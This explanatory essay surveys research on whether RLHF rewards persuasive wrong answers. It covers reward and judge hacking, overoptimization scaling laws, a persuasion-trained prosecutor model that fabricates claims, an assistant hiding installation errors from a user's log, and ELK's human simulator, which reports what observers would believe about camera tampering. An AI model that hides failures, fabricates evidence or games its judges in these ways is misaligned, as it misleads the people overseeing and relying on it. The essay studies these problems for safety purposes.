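# Do persuasive wrong answers limit what human feedback can teach AI?

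## What is the worry about using human approval to train AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer, and RLHF turns those preferences into a training signal. In his online textbook, the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF works to the extent that people can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes less certain as models take on longer and harder tasks.

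Suppose a model answers a two-choice question about a story of roughly 3,700 words. It picks the wrong answer and defends it with a fluent, consistent argument that includes a couple of quotations from the text. A reader has three minutes to decide whether the model is right, which is enough time to read about a fifth of the story at an ordinary pace. She can look up the quotations and find that they are genuine, but she is much less likely to find the scene, many pages later, that shows the answer is wrong, so she accepts it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put 35 people in roughly this position and found that RLHF had made a model's wrong answers more convincing to them.

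One such mistake does little harm. The worry is about what happens when the model learns from her verdict and thousands like it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

Approval-based training rewards a model when a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, accepts or prefers its answer. A model that imitates the judge can also give the reward. The main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with a model that already follows instructions. People look at samples of its answers and usually pick the better of two, though sometimes they accept or reject each answer on its own.

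People are too slow to judge everything a model produces during training. In the main stage of training described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, each update used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 prompts. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the answers. Early reward models output only a number. Newer ones write an assessment first. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a conversation and two candidate replies, analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the pair.

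The reinforcement learning itself comes last. The answering model produces several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the answering model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In a widely used version, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out along with its alternatives, each answer's weight in the update depends on how it compares with the others in its group:

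weight of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four answers to the story question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the weights are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the wrong answer with the quotations scored 0.9 and a clumsy defence of the right answer scored 0.1, the update pushes the model towards the wrong answer and away from the right one, because the calculation uses only the scores and never checks them against the story. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the size of the change but also takes no account of which answer was right.

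Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that people loosely call "the reward". Correctness is what the developer wants. For the story questions, groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers, but this procedure is far too expensive to repeat for every answer in a training run. The human verdict is what an individual with limited time concludes. The proxy is the automatic score that replaces the human verdict during training, normally the output of a reward model.

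The programming half of their study shows how reward, human approval and correctness can diverge. The human judges had ten minutes per program and mostly relied on writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore used a crude proxy for their judgment, rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the official suite. The proxy imitated the judges well. It correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). But the verdicts followed correctness rather loosely, correlating at only 0.49 with whether a program passed the whole suite of about 34 tests.

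There are two gaps, and they need different fixes. When a model exploits the gap between the proxy and the human verdict, people can often see that something has gone wrong. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarisation model that learned to score well on an automatic word-overlap measure by writing barely readable summaries. A better reward model or a fresh round of human labels can address that kind of failure. The gap between the human verdict and correctness is harder to fix. A perfect reward model would reproduce it exactly, and so would another million labels from the same people under the same three-minute limit.

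Both are openings for reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Judge hacking is reward hacking that works by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. The word "systematic" matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as a sum:

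score = true quality + bias + noise

On this account, reward hacking happens when training increases the bias term instead of true quality. A human judge's ratings can be broken down in the same way. Random mistakes don't favour any particular kind of answer, so they largely cancel over thousands of answers. But a consistent tendency to believe anything with statistics in it does not cancel, so the model can reliably raise its score by including statistics.

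### The argument for a ceiling

With these terms the worry can take the form of an argument:

1. Approval-based training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that its judge approves.
2. On some questions the judge approves of wrong answers when the argument for them is good enough.
3. As models become more capable, they argue for wrong answers so well that on those questions the judge accepts wrong answers about as readily as correct ones.
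4. Therefore, on those questions, further approval-based training eventually raises approval without raising correctness.

The first premise describes the method, and hardly anyone would deny that a good argument sometimes persuades judges to accept a wrong answer. The worry depends mostly on the claim that wrong answers come to be accepted as often as correct ones, which is not obvious. Skill at arguing helps correct answers too, and a model defending the truth has more genuine evidence to quote. With a better model, the reader with the story may accept more wrong answers but also more right ones, in which case the reward still favours being right. How the two rates change has to be measured.

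Training on human approval would favour persuasive errors even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone or know that they were errors. A more troubling version of the worry concerns a "human simulator", a model that works out the truth and then reports what a human observer would believe.

### What "ceiling" can mean

The conclusion is that correctness stops rising even as approval keeps rising. People who speak of a ceiling on human feedback can mean at least three different things.

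One possible result is a plateau, in which accuracy rises for a while and then levels off, after which further spending on labels and computing time increases only approval. Another is a decline, in which accuracy peaks and then falls because training replaces habits that produce correct answers with habits that produce persuasive ones. A decline is worse but in one respect easier to manage, since a developer who can see the peak can stop training there.

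The choice of measure can determine which of these a researcher sees. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using a weak AI judge's scores as the reward. Those scores rose until the end of training or close to it. Scores from a panel of three much stronger AI judges rose far less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain.

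In the remaining version of the claim, the limit applies only to questions people cannot check. Overall accuracy may then keep rising and hide the problem. Suppose judges can check 80% of questions, and accuracy on these rises from 70% to 95% while accuracy on the other 20% stays at 55%. Average accuracy rises from 67% to 87%, and a developer looking at the average would think training was going well. This is the most modest version of the claim and probably the easiest to believe. It is also the hardest to observe in practice, because usually nobody has an answer key for the questions it applies to. Experimenters get around this by restricting the judges, as Wen and colleagues did when they gave their readers three minutes and took the correct answers from people with unlimited time.

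### Where approval still supplies the signal in 2026

How much this worry matters depends on how much training still relies on human approval, and that share has changed. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker computes the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rewards from rules or verifiers the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. When a program compares a final answer with the known solution, the result doesn't depend on how well the model argues for its answer, so the worry in its original form does not arise on such tasks.

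Lambert also holds that preference training is largely about style. If it were only about style, a limit on what approval can teach would hardly matter, because a style that people approve of, such as a tone they find pleasant, is very nearly a good style.

But developers still use approval to train models on matters of substance. NVIDIA's engineers trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 kinds of task in their main, "verifiable" stage, but they also used a reward model built from human preferences throughout that stage, and followed it with a stage of pure RLHF. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), they added training on office work, where the model must deliver a spreadsheet or report that a human evaluator, or an AI standing in for one, would find acceptable, though a report that its reader accepts can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its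 model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, without specifying whether people or AI systems expressed the preferences. It adds that the company may train on conversations that users have rated with the thumbs buttons.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports that as the models in training became larger and more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than they were. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so the team built a reward model out of Ultra itself. This is an engineering observation without published measurements, and the models were exploiting a proxy for human judgment rather than a person. Still, one would expect this pattern if models' persuasive skill outgrows the judge's ability to evaluate their answers. NVIDIA could respond with a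 bigger reward model, but no comparable upgrade exists for the people whose preferences the reward model learns.

Other developers have moved further from human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. Instead, the model being trained grades answers itself, using written lists of criteria called rubrics. It learns to grade and to answer at the same time from a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek claims this makes the scoring highly robust.

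Results from outside the company give some reason for caution about AI judges in general. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as satisfied. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the model's newly gained credit that all three stronger judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The errors resemble those of a hurried human reader. The judge gave credit for two required points when the answer made only one, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

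So a stronger judge removed most of the exploitation, but not all of it, and the rubrics were also a problem. Even after training with the strong judge, AI judges grading without a rubric preferred the original model, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate. These comparisons use AI judges as their standard. The main experiments used a small model with seven billion parameters, though models two and four times that size showed the same exploitation under the weak medical judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar divergence between the training reward and a quality measure not used in training.

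Checks that involve no judgment can also fail. To train Ultra on software repairs, NVIDIA rewarded it when its fix passed hidden tests, and the engineers had to delete later versions of the code from the test environment and block downloads from GitHub so that the model could not copy the official fix. This kind of reward hacking involves no persuasion, and preventing it is a technical job. The larger limitation is that such checks don't suit every task. Yang and colleagues point out that every new task needs its own answer or test, that experts are expensive, and that open-ended work may have several good answers and no answer key. If an expert gets a reference answer wrong, the error also passes to every model trained against it. Verifiable rewards have therefore reduced the range of tasks in which a persuasive wrong answer can earn a reward, but the remaining tasks include much of medicine,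 research and professional advice, where errors are serious and hard for a layperson to spot.

In such cases, most proposed remedies keep the judge but change what she sees. The reader with the story was in effect the judge in a consultancy, a test setup in which one AI argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In a debate, two AIs argue against each other before the judge, so the second has a reason to point out the scene the first left out. Critique assistance gives the judge an AI-written list of flaws in an answer before she decides.

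## When does approval reward persuasion more than correctness?

Debate and critique assistance are meant to lower the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers. To see why that rate matters, write p for the share of a model's answers that are correct, a for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b for the share of wrong answers that she accepts, which is her false positive rate. The model's overall approval is then

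approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Training pushes this number up by whatever route is open. If accuracy improves a little, some answers move from the wrong group to the correct group, where the judge accepts them at rate a instead of rate b. Accuracy therefore earns (a − b) per unit, and a − b is the approval gap. If the wrong answers become a little more convincing instead, the gain applies to every answer that is still wrong, so a rise in b earns (1 − p) per unit. Unit for unit, making wrong answers convincing pays better than accuracy when

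1 − p > a − b

In a constructed example with p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, approval is 0.60. Raising accuracy (p) by ten percentage points would increase approval to 0.64, while raising the approval rate for wrong answers (b) by the same amount would increase it to 0.65. The table continues this example with a = 0.8 throughout.

| Approval rate of wrong answers (b) | Approval at 50% accuracy | Approval at 60% accuracy | Gain from ten points of accuracy |
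|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Each gain in persuasion reduces how much later improvements in accuracy raise approval. When b equals a, greater accuracy has no effect on approval, and when b exceeds a, greater accuracy lowers it. The last case could arise on questions where the right answer is dull or surprising and the wrong one is what the judge expected.

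Under this condition, the incentive shifts towards persuasion on questions that the model usually gets wrong and the judge can hardly check, and hard questions tend to have both properties. A model that is right 90% of the time has few wrong answers to make persuasive, so in the example it would gain 0.1 per unit of persuasion and 0.4 per unit of accuracy. Average accuracy and the average gap can both hide this. If the gap is 0.6 on four-fifths of the questions and −0.2 on the rest, it averages 0.44, yet training still pushes the model towards wrong answers on the remaining fifth.

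The formula gives the reward for each kind of improvement but leaves out how hard each is to achieve. A training step usually changes several things at once, and roughly

change in approval = (a − b) × change in p + p × change in a + (1 − p) × change in b

Suppose the model in the example becomes five points less accurate and ten points more convincing when it is wrong. Approval rises from 0.60 to 0.635, so training would reinforce the change. Whether this happens in practice depends on which changes the model can learn most easily.

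### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

A judge who is often wrong can still teach a model a great deal. If judges err at random 30% of the time, they accept 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The approval gap is again 0.4, and approval is 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the share of the model's answers that are correct. A model that is right half the time scores 0.50, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.66. The model cannot change b, the rate at which judges accept wrong answers, so it can score higher only by being right more often.

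Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to reinforcement learning that compares answers within a group. They use Youden's index, the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which is the approval gap under another name. In their simplified model, where every answer is either good or bad,

speed at which p rises = η × (approval gap / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

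Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With any positive gap, accuracy climbs towards 100%, though more slowly when the gap is smaller. With a gap of zero, accuracy drifts, and with a negative gap it falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with randomly corrupted rewards. As they had predicted, accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

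Other experiments show more variation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the gap is 0.4, as in the example above. Gupta and Joshi also report that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting. Wrongly accepting an answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, even when the gap is the same.

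So random error does less harm, and it is fairly easy to correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two corrections to the training signal that use the checker's error rates, and both improved results. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

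Persuasion is an exploitable error, because the model's own answers determine how often wrong answers are accepted. Rad and colleagues allow that the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers may drift during training. If they do, the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment, so accepting correct answers more often at the start doesn't guarantee a good final result. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI verifier that worked without reference answers and caught 68% of wrong answers when a weak model wrote them, but only 17% when a strong model did. They call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

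There is no theory of when this happens, but there is a careful experiment. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract long decimals. Their checker had the right answer, but they altered it to also accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly reasoned properly, but its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 86% with the unaltered checker.

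The difference came from the habits the model picked up along with each word. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how common it was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers and to a plateau if they tended to appear in better ones, since the model then collected full reward without improving further.

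They also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the true number. Within about 50 steps, the model had learned to give approximately right answers, the false positive rate was near 100%, and progress stopped. This is the case b = a. When they halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above the true number or only the part below it, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained model was worse because the reward now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how the trained model will turn out.

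A magic word is not an argument, and a human judge might grow suspicious after seeing it a thousand times. But AI judges that read the whole answer can fail in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned during extended training to get a "yes" from an AI evaluator for incorrect solutions, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. That is much less ground truth than Egashira and colleagues needed for "python", where only a correct checker at every second step was enough. It is hard to predict how much ground truth a developer would need.

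### When correct answers become more persuasive too

The example so far has held a fixed, but skill at arguing also helps correct answers. If a and b both rise by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is still 0.4 and the reward for accuracy is unchanged. If the truth is easier to argue for, the gap may widen.

But a cannot rise above 1, and it usually starts closer to that limit than b does. Suppose better writing halves the judge's rejections of both correct and wrong answers. She now rejects 10% of correct answers instead of 20%, and 30% of wrong ones instead of 60%, so the gap between a and b shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. Another halving brings it to 0.1. Reducing both kinds of rejection by the same proportion never makes the gap negative, so on its own it would slow learning but not reverse it. For b to match or exceed a, the model needs techniques that work especially well for wrong answers, such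 as inventing evidence or leaving out details that count against the answer.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied which techniques a model learns when it is rewarded only for persuasion. Using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, they gave a model the role of prosecutor and a fixed list of evidence, and rewarded it for how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. The model always argued for conviction, so it could not increase its reward by choosing the correct side. When the juror started out sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six over 100 training steps.

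Across 8,800 transcripts, the techniques most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief included plain logical argument as well as misrepresentation and false information. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest techniques, and Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever was easiest to discover. Their juror was a language model, so the result is about what the prosecutor learns and is weaker evidence of what would persuade people.

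The rates a and b are averages over the answers a model gives now, but long training shifts the model towards the answers that score highest, however rare they were at the start. Under heavy optimisation, the result therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring wrong answer the model can find outscores the highest-scoring correct one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a constructed example of three possible answers to one prompt.

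| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first the reward looks trustworthy, because it correctly ranks the first answer above the second and the third rarely appears. RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ weakens the penalty and so strengthens optimisation. As λ shrinks, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 while the first answer displaces the second. It then falls as the third answer displaces the first, reaching 0.55 at λ = 0.005 and approaching 0.4 as λ shrinks further. The third answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the first's, so a developer who optimised gently would never notice the problem.

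The third answer could win only because the model occasionally produced it. The same is true of correct answers, since Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an answer the model never gives. If one answer in a hundred is correct, a group of 16 contains a correct one only about 15% of the time. But a more convincing version of a wrong answer is probably a small variation on something the model already writes. So on hard questions, the model may learn to write more persuasive wrong answers before it learns to write correct ones, even if the judge would have preferred the best correct answer.

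On easier questions, training can favour correctness. In the phrase experiments of Egashira and colleagues, rare phrases that accompanied bad answers became even rarer. Correct answers were already earning rewards, so they displaced these phrases before the model could learn to exploit them.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Four years earlier, OpenAI researchers had measured a rise and fall like the one in the three-answer example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout training but found human labels too expensive. They replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against one of them. The smaller model's score kept rising,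 while the gold model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

For reinforcement learning the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could be optimised further against them before quality fell.

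Gao and colleagues also proved that if the proxy were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true score would lag behind the proxy but keep rising with it. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain the fall they observed, which they attribute mostly to answers unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, a reward model that has learned from examples in which longer answers were better will make the exploitable error of still rewarding length when it no longer helps.

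"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a result that counts against the worry that persuasive wrong answers limit what human feedback can teach. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, although the worry implies that the more capable model should do more damage. The paper tested only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation, and considered the models too weak to actively manipulate a judge. It warned that its scaling curves might break down once models could.

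A more basic limitation is that the gold model was right by definition, so the experiment could measure how far a proxy diverged from the gold model but not whether the gold model's own judgments were wrong. Gao and colleagues state that their setting leaves out cases where labellers choose answers that only appear to match their intent.

Later work extended the curve but did not close that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences are the standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for it, so developers cannot use them to predict how far extra labels would postpone the peak.

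### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) deals with the judge's own errors. The judge knows what she wants but sees only part of what the model did. In the main example, she is a user whose AI assistant installs software, and she sees only a log. The assistant can run an installation with a command that discards error messages, so when the log contains no message about a program, she cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors if she seldom suspects a hidden failure, and to install the program openly if she is suspicious enough.

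The general result rests on several assumptions:

- The model sees everything, and what happened fully determines what the judge sees.
- The judge forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the behaviour that seems better under that belief, more reliably the bigger the difference seems.
- She gives unlimited comparisons but does not know how the model tends to behave.
- The training method treats her as if she had seen everything.

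Under these conditions, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the judge. Lang and colleagues prove that if this behaviour looks better to the judge than the best behaviour but is actually worse, the trained model must differ from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways. It may lead the judge to overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real performance so that she underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. For example, an assistant overjustifies when it clutters the log with unwanted details to prove that an installation succeeded. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

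A behaviour's apparent value is its true value plus the judge's overestimate, minus her underestimate. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that a worse behaviour can look best only if the judge's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. If the best behaviour is worth 10 and the one that looks best is worth 7, her errors must favour the second by at least 3. The same arithmetic applies to the approval formula, where wrong answers earn more approval than correct ones only if the judge's mistakes make up for the whole difference.

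The theorem describes where training leads if judges have blind spots that matter, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Lang and colleagues also assume that the judge's observations depend on the state of the world, and they exclude an AI that tells her what happened. Their framework therefore covers a hidden error message but does not directly cover a fluent argument for the wrong answer, which is the case most relevant to this question. They expect results in practice to be no better than under their assumptions, because real judges are less consistent than the one they describe.

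Lang and colleagues used small simulations to test whether a developer could correct for the judge's blind spots. They gave the learning method an exact description of what the judge would believe on seeing each log. In three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, the corrected method found the best behaviour. It failed in the fourth because some outcomes look identical in the log. A successful installation leaves the same log entries whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how differently the user would value the two outcomes.

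A real developer would also have to guess the judge's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that learning the right goal is no longer guaranteed when the developer's model of those beliefs cannot represent the real ones. Ordinary RLHF has this problem because it assumes the judge's beliefs are accurate.

Li and colleagues instead change the information the reward is based on. They train a second AI to read the full record and point out deception, and a verifier checks its accusations before the first model is penalised. They prove that honest behaviour prevails if the penalty exceeds the gain from deception and the verifier's errors stay below half the reward for a correct accusation. The result therefore applies only if persuasive accusations or defences cannot push the verifier's errors past that limit.

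The remaining suggestion from Lang and colleagues is to let the judge ask the model about what she could not see. That would help only if the model reported what it had worked out, but training on her approval may have taught it to give the answers she would expect.

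## Would a trained model report what it knows or what its judges would believe?

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train a model to tell a judge, when she asked, what it had worked out about things she couldn't see. They didn't find a method they could trust in every case, and their report mostly describes how each attempt could fail.

The running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, the developer trains a second model to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

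Some of the actions it finds keep the diamond safe. Others might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing a diamond after a theft. The owner can't tell from the video which has happened. But the predictor could only predict the video correctly by taking the tampering into account, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. They rely on clear cases, where part of the model's computation tracks a fact and the model predicts better because of it.

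The developer therefore adds a question-answering part, the reporter, which can draw on everything the predictor has computed. She trains it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, about situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened. She hopes it will still answer truthfully about situations people can't follow. She could also install more cameras, but the security system could learn to fool those too, and she would have to keep adding more.

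### Two reporters with the same training score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, in which evidence about some variables changes the estimates of others. The two networks can contain different variables. The human's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

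One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the human should believe by converting the predictor's estimates into the human's terms. For example, it might go through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then name the matching location. Another, the human simulator, uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

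| Situation | Observer's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Theft with obvious tampering | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training questions come only from the first two rows. Both reporters answer all of them correctly, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Nobody knows in advance which reporter training would produce. That depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well.

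Suppose that among 10,000 training examples there are 20 thefts that people missed and labelled "safe". The direct translator answers "stolen" in these cases and scores 99.8%. The human simulator repeats the mistake and scores 100%, so training favors it. Only predictable mistakes have this effect, because a reporter can't learn to predict random ones. If every label were correct, both would score 100%, and training still wouldn't favor the direct translator.

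Christiano and colleagues regard mislabelling as the easier half of the problem, because a training method that favoured the direct translator could tolerate a few errors. They suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, having an AI point out possible mistakes before people give their judgements, and rechecking the few examples that influence the reporter most. The tolerable error rate may still be very low. A developer who needed a billion examples with no mistakes would need a rate below one in a billion.

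Ordinary RLHF is worse off than this, because it collects verdicts on whatever the model produces, including cases like the undetectable theft. In such cases the judge approves "safe" and rejects "stolen", so the approval gap is negative.

### Deception without persuasion

The human simulator offers no argument and leaves the observer believing what she would have believed anyway. It could be a fixed calculation with no goals. This version of the worry requires only a model that is good at predicting people, whereas the argument for a ceiling depends on models becoming better at defending wrong answers.

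The harm comes from using the human simulator's answers to choose plans. Suppose the search turns up ten plans that protect the diamond and thirty that only keep the camera showing a diamond. The direct translator approves the ten protective plans, and the human simulator approves all forty. If the search picks at random from the plans the human simulator approves, it picks a deceptive one three times out of four, even though no part of the system was searching for deceptive plans. If deceptive plans are easier to find than protective ones, a more thorough search makes this worse.

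A reward model is a human simulator by design, because it is trained to predict human verdicts. Adding a question-answering part to an AI system therefore helps only if that part learns to do something other than predict those verdicts.

### Attempted fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method would produce a bad reporter. The world can be unlikely, but it must be coherent and the failure must be unambiguous, meaning that the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing better. They chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon after they pass that level, with little warning. Under this standard, a method can fail the test and still work well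 in practice.

Some proposals add training examples that the human simulator would get wrong. For example, a person could operate the vault herself, try to fool her colleagues, and then label what really happened. If the software has a hundred flaws she might exploit, an observer will think of only a few, and a simulator of that observer will miss the tampering. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all hundred. That reporter would get every training question right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

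AI assistants might teach people the physics. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods can produce honest assistants, but they still find a counterexample. The predictor is learned by gradient descent, which automatically adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that produces explanations people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited computation, people would still understand less than the predictor, and the reporter could simulate what these better-informed people would believe.

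A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they could never have discovered it. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then people using it couldn't answer the training questions.

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalise features that the human simulator should have.

| What the developer penalises | Why this should favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
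|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of a person | The dictionary grows with the predictor, but the model of a person stays the same size |
| Computation time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person well enough for the training questions may be cheap |
| Use of the last stages of the prediction | It doesn't need the finished video | What people will believe may be settled before what will happen is |
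| Working with many different predictors | It fits only one, while the simulator can use any predicted video | The simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency across similar situations | Its answers don't depend on whether tampering is visible | A bad reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks |

In the counterexample about the last stages of the prediction, a careful robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, the observer is certain to see nothing wrong, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter rewarded in training for answering early will say that the diamond is safe.

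Some of these counterexamples are less convincing than others. Christiano and colleagues think that a clever set of training questions might still make computation penalties work, and they call their argument against consistency checks far from watertight. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

In early 2022 their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered outsiders prizes for better proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. It awarded prizes to ideas that survived the counterexamples published by then, and then described new counterexamples. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Truthful answers should help with this,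 but a reporter could also encode information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

### Is "human simulator" the right name?

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects that the name suggests an AI that wants to look good to people. The post instead attributes the problem to the reporter's structure. A bad reporter works out answers from the video instead of reading them off the predictor. It might reason much as a human does, but it could also use quite different concepts and still answer every question that people can answer. It then fails on harder questions because it lacks the ability to answer them, whatever it "wants".

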